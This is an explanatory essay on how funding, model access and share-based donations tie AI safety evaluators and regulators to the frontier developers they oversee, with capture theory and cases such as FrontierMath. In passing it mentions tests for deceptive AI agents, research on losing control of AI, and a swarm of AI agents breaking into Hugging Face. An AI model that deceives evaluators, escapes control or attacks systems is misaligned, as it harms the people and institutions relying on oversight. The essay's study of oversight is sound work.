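# Keeping AI safety organisations independent of the companies they oversee

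## What independence and capture mean, and who is involved

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs a company's permission to examine that company's models before release or its internal records.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they earn money by releasing them. Over the past few years, a loose collection of outside organisations has begun to check these companies. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some campaign for laws, and governments have set up offices that write rules or run their own tests. Nearly all of these bodies depend on the developers for money, access, staff or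 information. People disagree about how far that dependence changes what the overseers find or which rules governments adopt. Many critics hold that developers use their position to weaken oversight. Others hold that certain developers, together with donors who share their outlook, promote oversight that suits them and burdens their rivals.

### The organisations and what they need

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices and claims. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. Above all, evaluators need early use of a model, answers from the people who trained it and sometimes access to internal documents. They also need to run models many times, which is expensive. METR accepts large amounts of free usage from developers for this, but no cash. By contrast, Apollo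 Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and older industries.

Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work with public money. They test unreleased models largely under voluntary agreements, so they too need the developer's consent. A regulator such as the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has legal powers to demand information. Its problem is more often a lack of expertise, because officials have to understand a system fairly well to know what to demand. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance usually turn to the dominant technology companies for help, even though those companies have a stake in the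 answer.

University researchers, such as those at Stanford or Berkeley, need models and the computing power to study them, and many also need grants. Advocacy non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode need little directly from developers. They use information that companies publish or insiders disclose, and rely on donations for funding. Their donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, need nothing from developers to operate, though a donor may own shares in a developer.

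These organisations also depend on each other. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. A regulator can therefore take part of its method from an evaluator that learned about the newest models with the developers' consent, and so may depend on developers more than its accounts suggest. Developers want credibility, which only outsiders can supply. That gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power, though a developer can usually find another evaluator more easily than an evaluator can find another comparable developer.

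### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a second interest that could bias a person's or organisation's judgement, whether or not it does, so the term does not imply misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict even if she rules against it. For an evaluator, the second interest may be a fee or the hope of testing the next model. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the group is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

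Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished two kinds of independence. Independence in fact is freedom from undue influence. Independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable outsider who knew all the ties would believe. An organisation can have one without the other. In a recent case, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and drafted a summary of the results. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording, which Anthropic printed in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. METR disclosed all this at the top of its own page, and its judgement may have been entirely its own. But a reader who sees only the final wording cannot check that, so METR loses some independence in appearance even if Anthropic changed nothing of substance.

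METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger assessment, raised the same difficulty about evidence. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Even so, readers must largely trust that the evidence supports the conclusions.

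The opposite mismatch, where someone looks independent but may not be, gets less attention. A professor with no developer funding would pass most disclosure checks but may be hoping for a job at a developer.

### Stigler and the politics of concentrated interests

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars usually trace the idea to *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

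Stigler began with the state's unique power to coerce lawfully. An industry can profit from that power through cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or fixed prices. He expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it.

It is harder to explain why a democratic public agrees to pay. Stigler put the cost of US oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, that was about $25 each, too little to make it worth anyone's while to study the policy, let alone campaign against it. The oil companies gained enough from the quotas to justify a major political effort. Voters also could not decide on quotas separately, because they elected a representative to settle hundreds of matters, most of which did not concern them. A representative who refused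 favours to ten large industries gave all ten a reason to back an opponent, while the people who would have paid for those favours seldom united to defend him. Parties need votes and resources, and an organised industry can deliver both. According to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021), Stigler was drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a compact group of producers can act together more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers.

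Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. His model accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. He also tested the theory on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and pharmacists, but described those results as not robust.

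This is thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and the first weakness listed in another anniversary essay in ProMarket is that Stigler "overclaims". His reasoning about incentives has held up better than his generalisation. It fits AI because a few companies have enormous sums at stake in the rules, while a dangerous model might harm nearly everyone. But developers are not the only concentrated interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies among the groups that AI threatens and that could try to sway a central AI regulator. Stigler allowed for such opposition, and expected a cohesive group to delay or block what an industry wanted.

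The industries Stigler described mostly wanted regulation, because it kept out new competitors. An industry can also want less regulation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, calls it corrosive capture when firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the public interest would recommend. The two accusations in the AI debate correspond to these two patterns. According to *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), commentators on AI have mostly used "capture" in Stigler's narrower sense, so discussions of capture can leave out the weakening of rules altogether.

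### Influence through information and culture

In Stigler's account, officials trade policy for support. Later writers described how an industry can get the policies it wants from officials who would never make such a trade.

One form of capture works through information. US agencies that make rules must by law consider every comment they receive, and the law sets no limit on length or complexity. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described the effects on rules about pollution and toxic substances. Well-funded parties send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule. Public interest groups run out of time and experts and drop out. The agency's overstretched staff are left dealing with one side, which can wear them down without persuading them. Wagner called this information capture, and observed that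 it works even on officials who are determined to resist it and can happen without anyone intending it.

Wei and colleagues also use the term for setting the agenda of a policy debate and for controlling what officials know by releasing information selectively, withholding it or giving false information. For frontier AI, withholding information from officials probably matters more than flooding them with it, because one company holds the key facts about an unreleased model and a regulator can't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists.

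The other route to capture is cultural. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) asks why US financial regulators so often sided with the banks before the crisis of 2007–2009, in many cases sincerely. He proposes that officials more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. This can happen without payment or pressure. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another, experimenters named some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by the team setting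 up a new consumer protection agency. An official from the bank's own regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the official for a member of that team.

Laboratory games for small sums are quite different from writing a capital rule, and the anecdote is weak evidence. Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) completely conceded the problem. He kept the idea because rules against bribery and similar practices do nothing about friendship or prestige, and an industry has every reason to cultivate both.

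### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

If influence can be this diffuse, almost any decision that pleases an industry can look like capture. Carpenter and Moss complain that observers use the word far too quickly. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, not what the commission went on to do.

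In place of such evidence they set three requirements. Whoever alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted with the aim of bringing about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

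Neither a motive nor a benefit satisfies the third requirement. An industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to serve the industry too.

Suppose developers lobby against a clause that would require outside tests before a model's release, and the legislature drops it. The lobbying alone is ordinary influence. Someone who calls it capture has to argue that the tests would have been worth their cost, which a defender of the decision can contest. They must also show that the clause would have had a fair chance of passing without the lobbying. Legislators might have dropped it because the tests were immature, in which case the developers got what they wanted without capture. The same requirements apply to the opposite charge, that a developer supported a licensing rule to keep out smaller rivals. Carpenter and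 Moss add that groups outside the regulated industry, such as unions or activists, can also capture a regulation, so the test applies to donors and safety groups too.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this strict standard may cause scholars to miss real cases. Kwak's chapter in their volume describes some likely ones. He judged that much financial deregulation before the crisis was within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time, which makes the first requirement very hard to meet, but he still asked why reasonable disagreements kept ending in the banks' favour. Wagner's unintended information capture fails the third requirement by definition. A practice may therefore distort oversight and deserve a remedy without counting as capture in the strict sense.

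Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak when special interests reduce the good that regulation does but still leave the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or wholly replaced. They suspect that weak capture is common. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not regard US AI policy as captured, though many worried about the industry's influence.

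### Why a tie does not settle the matter

The test concerns public policy, but it also helps in judging an evaluator's report. A tie to the developer does not by itself show bias. A critic also needs some idea of what an evaluator without the tie would have written, and evidence that the actual report departs from it in the developer's favour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also wrote that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. At the time, METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic held a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information before publication.

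So METR disagreed openly on a point that mattered, despite its dependence. One such disagreement cannot show that the rest of the report would have read the same without the tie. Comparing drafts with published texts, or comparing the findings of dependent and independent evaluators on the same model, would provide better evidence.

The absence of a tie doesn't prove independence either. The influences that Kwak describes don't appear in financial disclosures. An evaluator that takes nothing from developers still has donors, who may hope for alarming or reassuring results, and its staff may have held firm views on AI risk long before they ran a test. A developer's choice of evaluator can also bias the overall picture, even if every report is honest. If a developer can choose among five evaluators with no financial tie to it, it can pick the one whose methods find the fewest problems. That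 evaluator can report exactly what it believes, and the public will still get the mildest of five assessments.

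## Money that developers pay directly to those who study them

A developer can hire an evaluator, fund a professor's study, let a research group run its models for free, pay into an industry fund or help to start an institute. In each case, the developer can withhold only what it has not yet given, so the recipient has more reason to worry about future support than about past support.

### Fees, grants and free model use

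A developer that pays an evaluator a fee can withhold the next contract. An agreement can guarantee payment for the current job whatever the evaluator finds, but it rarely obliges the developer to hire the evaluator again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes developers as bringing in outside assessors at the time and level of detail most likely to be informative, which leaves both choices to the developers.

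Large firms depend less on payments from any one developer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Losing that contract would hardly affect Accenture, though the firm may have other business with Anthropic to protect.

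Grants vary more in their terms, as two OpenAI programmes on young people show. In September 2026 OpenAI invited proposals for $5 million of research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for a single project. *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical essay on the programme by SmarterArticles, reports that a panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts reviews the proposals alongside advisers. OpenAI promised to judge proposals partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings, favourable or not. It encourages publication but does not require it. It also does not ask researchers to register their plans in advance, a step that would make it harder for them to change a study's main question after seeing the data. Researchers are apparently free to publish findings unfavourable to OpenAI, but those who hope for a second grant can also choose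 not to.

SmarterArticles also objects to OpenAI's control over which questions get studied, since the company's own reviewers help decide which studies get money. A study of whether a chatbot built to hold attention can be safe for a fifteen-year-old at all might threaten the product far more than a study of which design features help teenagers.

OpenAI accepted stricter terms two months later, when it pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. The company wrote in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that research teams would keep control of their conclusions and that findings would be published even if they were negative or inconclusive. These terms make it much harder to suppress a result, although the teams may still hope for further money.

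In August 2026, OpenAI divided $1 million in cash among 14 policy projects, about $70,000 each, and offered up to $1 million in further support, according to Chalfant (2026) in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The recipients ranged from the American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute. A grant of that size is too small to make a think tank dependent on OpenAI, but it could determine what one of its researchers works on that year.

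Free model use is harder to value. Developers bill for use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text. METR gives no figure for the free tokens it receives, which it uses for research and everyday engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes has acknowledged that several developers have continued this free access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic has also supplied equipment and office space to six METR employees working on its premises. None of this appears as income from a developer, but METR would have to pay for much of it if the developers stopped providing it.

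### Whether evaluators should charge developers

METR refuses developers' money partly because it judges the arguments that developers make for the safety of their own models, and a reader has more reason to trust that judgement if the developer is not also METR's customer. METR adds that independent funding has let it choose the most promising research. It once accepted donations from individual employees of developers, within limits, but now accepts none from employees of frontier companies.

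The policy makes hiring harder, because METR competes for staff with companies that pay extremely well. In an appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising to some degree limited whom METR could hire. That limit has since loosened. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. An evaluator can therefore refuse developers' money and still grow large, but METR is unusually well known, and a new evaluator could not count on as much funding. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

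Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges developers market value, at least until the field finds something better. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation, and takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Distinguishing fees from gifts is sensible because a fee buys a defined piece of work, while a gift can leave the recipient feeling vaguely obliged. Charging also makes the company that profits from a model pay for checking it.

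Apollo also expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply, so it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents.

Apollo's rule against payment by result stops the current fee from depending on the findings, but a developer can still respond to a harsh report by hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. Apollo's product business could add to the problem, because it is looking for its first customers among companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. Apollo could end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.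 Apollo has tried to guard against commercial pressure by reserving one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission first.

METR's policy has a different gap, which METR has described candidly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but METR still took the companies' feelings into account despite having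 accepted no money from them.

On balance, METR's position looks stronger for any single report, because a developer has one less thing to take away. METR could even buy its own tokens for released models, though it could not buy access to unreleased ones. Apollo's position is easier for a newcomer to copy, and the field will need more evaluators than donors are likely to support. Few people seem to regard direct payment as the right permanent arrangement. Apollo treats it as provisional, and when Anthropic hired Accenture, it said it would be better to use government money or a pooled fund from which someone other than the developer chooses and pays evaluators.

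### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over developer money concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, created the test and announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3, which had scored 25.2% on the FrontierMath benchmark when the previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day in a new version of its paper. The first four versions had not mentioned that support, as the critical post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out. Epoch still did not explain that day who owned the problems or who had seen the answers.

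Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms of its agreement with OpenAI only after criticism spread. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for a reserved set that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked to name OpenAI before announcing the benchmark in November, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3.

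The contract never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Most of the more than 60 contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the post that The Decoder cited. Some might have declined or asked for different terms if they had known.

The agreement left Epoch free to publish a poor score for o3, but it gave OpenAI access to answers that its competitors lacked. This access does not show that OpenAI used the answers to improve o3's score, though readers who saw the 25.2% result had no independent way to rule that out.

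Epoch then prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that it could compare models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. OpenAI meanwhile commissioned a harder set of problems. In its later description of the benchmark, which Our World in Data reproduces, Epoch notes OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to some of the problems.

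The reserved problems are probably the most useful of these changes. Readers who learn from a disclosure that a score might be unreliable can use a comparison on unseen answers to help find out whether it is.

### Industry funds and company-backed institutes

A fund with several contributors should weaken the tie between any one developer and any one recipient. The main example so far is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund amounts to a little over $10 million. At first, an outside non-profit called the Meridian Institute ran it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the institute as the fund's independent administrator.

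Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that the Forum has managed the fund itself since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' own association now decides how to spend the remaining money, and it plans narrowly defined projects on urgent research problems. This matters even if the Forum shows no favouritism, because under Meridian a researcher who embarrassed a developer could expect someone outside the association to read their next application.

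In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several universities, as well as SecureBio, for work on whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research, for work on detecting deceptive agents. Two weeks earlier Apollo had published its rule against miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates. Apollo does not evaluate the Forum, so the grant does not break the rule as worded. But several of the fund's contributors build the kind of models that Apollo tests, and a rule about direct grants does little to limit money that arrives through an association.

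The fund probably has too little money left to make many recipients dependent on it. But the companies that finance it could still decline to add more, and a research group that had planned on another round of funding would have no contract to enforce.

The Youth AI Safety Institute is much larger. Its budget is $20 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the institute in May 2026 to set safety standards for the AI products that children use and test products against them. In its launch statement, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI) and the social media company Pinterest as industry-related funders, alongside philanthropic donors such as the Walton Family Foundation.

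The technology writer John Gruber (2026) wished the institute well but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Geoffrey Fowler, the institute's first new employee, had already said that funders get no say over what it publishes, and that he had criticised Amazon while working for a newspaper that Jeff Bezos owned. Common Sense Media claims complete editorial independence and bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the institute's advisory board. It acknowledges on its website that some funders make products the institute tests.

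These terms cover what a funder may do to a report, but not whether the funder renews its support. The effect of losing that support depends on the amounts, and Common Sense Media lists its funders without stating how much each gives. The institute could carry on without the companies if they provide a tenth of its budget, but it would have to cut staff if they provide half.

Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that people should judge it by its record. Before the launch, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", so it was willing to criticise products linked to two of its later funders. The record since the launch is less informative. In late August 2026, the newest product review on the Youth AI Safety Institute homepage was one from July that rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk", and Google is not among the listed funders.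 The next reviews of ChatGPT and Claude will be more useful for judging the institute.

Common Sense Media also has a political tie to OpenAI. In January 2026 it announced that the two had merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. Reed says the institute will leave advocacy to its parent organisation, but a rating that upset OpenAI could now put the alliance at risk as well as a donation.

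### Evidence from medicine and credit ratings

AI has too few comparable evaluations for anyone to measure the effect of payment across the field. Researchers have had better opportunities elsewhere.

In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to support a conclusion.

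Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors unaware of who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also influence a study in ways these checks miss, for instance by testing a drug against a weak alternative. The comparison is limited because companies may choose to pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work.

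Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They once earned their money from investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's. Once both charged issuers, the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's had raised its grades. It raised them only for bonds where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker.

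Since both agencies graded the same bonds, differences between the bonds cannot easily explain the result. But the evidence comes from one change at one agency half a century ago, and higher grades are not necessarily wrong.

An AI evaluator that disappoints a developer risks losing future fees, much as a rating agency did when it disappointed an issuer. The medical evidence suggests that critics should ask not only whether an evaluator ran its tests properly, but also who chose the questions and how the summary describes the results. A developer that commissions an evaluation can negotiate both.

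The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Drug companies often design and run the trials they sponsor, whereas METR and Apollo devise many of their own tests and depend on the developer mainly for the model and information about it. The result the payer wants is also less obvious in AI. OpenAI had reason to want a high score on FrontierMath, but a developer would usually prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. Many bond issuers also needed a rating to reach investors, while a developer can often release a model without any outside evaluation. A developer may therefore respond to a strict evaluator by hiring none, so evaluators could face more pressure to please their clients than rating agencies did.

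If payment distorts AI evaluations, the bond study suggests looking for the distortion first in large contracts and in evaluations of models close to a developer's own danger threshold. In those cases, a small change in judgement can affect whether the company must delay a release.

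## Donations whose value depends on AI company shares

An evaluator that refuses developers' money usually turns to philanthropists, and many of those who care about AI safety have invested in AI companies or work for them. A safety organisation that depends on their donations could lose income when a developer's share price falls, even if no donor tries to influence it. It might also hesitate to publish findings that would lower the share price. Its donors also have a large say in what it studies, whatever they own.

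### From a donor's shares to an evaluator's budget

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors and is the largest private funder of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024. That total includes global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

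Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The newspaper estimated the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

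The shares may have gone to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, which had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024 according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings. Those figures predate the transfer, so they do not show whether the foundation received the shares. Unless the recipient is named, outsiders cannot tell whether the Anthropic stake will pay for Coefficient's AI safety grants, malaria nets or something else.

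Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, shows why the answer could matter. It received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to analyse the breach. An organisation that investigated OpenAI therefore gets much of its budget from a funder whose main donors helped to start OpenAI's closest rival.

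Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has similar ties. He led Anthropic's first big funding round in May 2021, worth $124 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has distributed about $150 million since 2019 and whose recommendations have led to funding for METR. But Tallinn made a fortune from Skype long before Anthropic existed, so his grants may depend much less on Anthropic's share price than these ties suggest.

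### Anthropic's listing and the gifts that wait on it

Until recently, most of this wealth existed only on paper. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a stock market listing. It sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, a fall of more than a fifth in three sessions.

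Little of the money can be donated yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders may have to wait until November 2027, although some of their shares could become available around the same time as the employees'.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic's matching gifts would add about $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. Anthropic would then supply roughly 70% of the total. A safety organisation that accepts an employee's matched gift also accepts money from the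 developer, though the employee chooses where it goes.

The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Since Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a grant from it would be much like a grant from Anthropic itself. Anthropic has not yet said when the fund will start paying out.

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are the largest and least certain of these commitments. The pledged equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients. The founders could also keep most of their votes after giving away most of their wealth. According to the filing, a company they organised will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder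 matters and no claim on profits. A trust controls another class of share, which elects most of the board.

The OpenAI Foundation owns shares in the company it controls, so its ability to make grants rises and falls with OpenAI's value. Smith expects the foundation and Coefficient to become the two main channels for new AI wealth. One of the foundation's priorities is "AI resilience", a field in which Coefficient has also made many grants. The foundation is a more awkward donor than an outside investor for a group that wants to study OpenAI, because the foundation has legal responsibility for the company as well as a financial stake in it.

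Berger told Smith in September 2026 that AI company shares might add "$40-ish billion" a year to American giving. The figure came from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

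The projection assumed that both companies would list. Nine days after the interview appeared, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI would delay its listing. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a market debut "ill-advised". So only one of the two listings has happened. The spending rate is also a guess, because wealthy people often give more slowly than they promise. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but do not require any payout in a given year.

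Charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for much of the $40 billion, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient. But AI safety is a small field. If donors gave it only 2% of the $40 billion, it would receive $800 million a year, more than twice the $336 million that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates Coefficient and its predecessor have directed to AI safety research since 2017.

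### What a fall in the shares would do to a grantee

Suppose a funder has $1 billion, half of it in shares of one AI developer. If the shares fall by 60%, that half shrinks from $500 million to $200 million, and the funder's total assets fall by 30% to $700 million. If the funder then cuts all its grants by the same 30%, a safety organisation that gets $4 million of its $10 million budget from this funder loses $1.2 million, or 12% of its budget.

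The general rule is to multiply the three proportions:

share of budget from the funder × share of the funder's assets in the developer × fall in the share price = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Most organisations could survive a 12% cut, but that figure assumes that the other $6 million is safe. If all the organisation's donors hold half their wealth in the same developer, its whole budget falls by 30%, however many donors it has. Adding donors protects a grantee only if their wealth comes from different sources.

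Coefficient has mostly spent money made from Facebook, and Anthropic's employees have barely begun to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the present position when it describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", but the description could become accurate within a few years. A serious accident at a developer would then probably increase the demand for outside investigators and, by lowering the developer's share price, leave their donors with less to spend.

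The 12% is an average across grantees, and funders rarely cut every grant by the same percentage. One with large reserves may hold its grants steady through a bad year. Another may honour its existing commitments and take the whole cut from new applicants, in which case an established evaluator keeps its full funding while a newcomer gets none.

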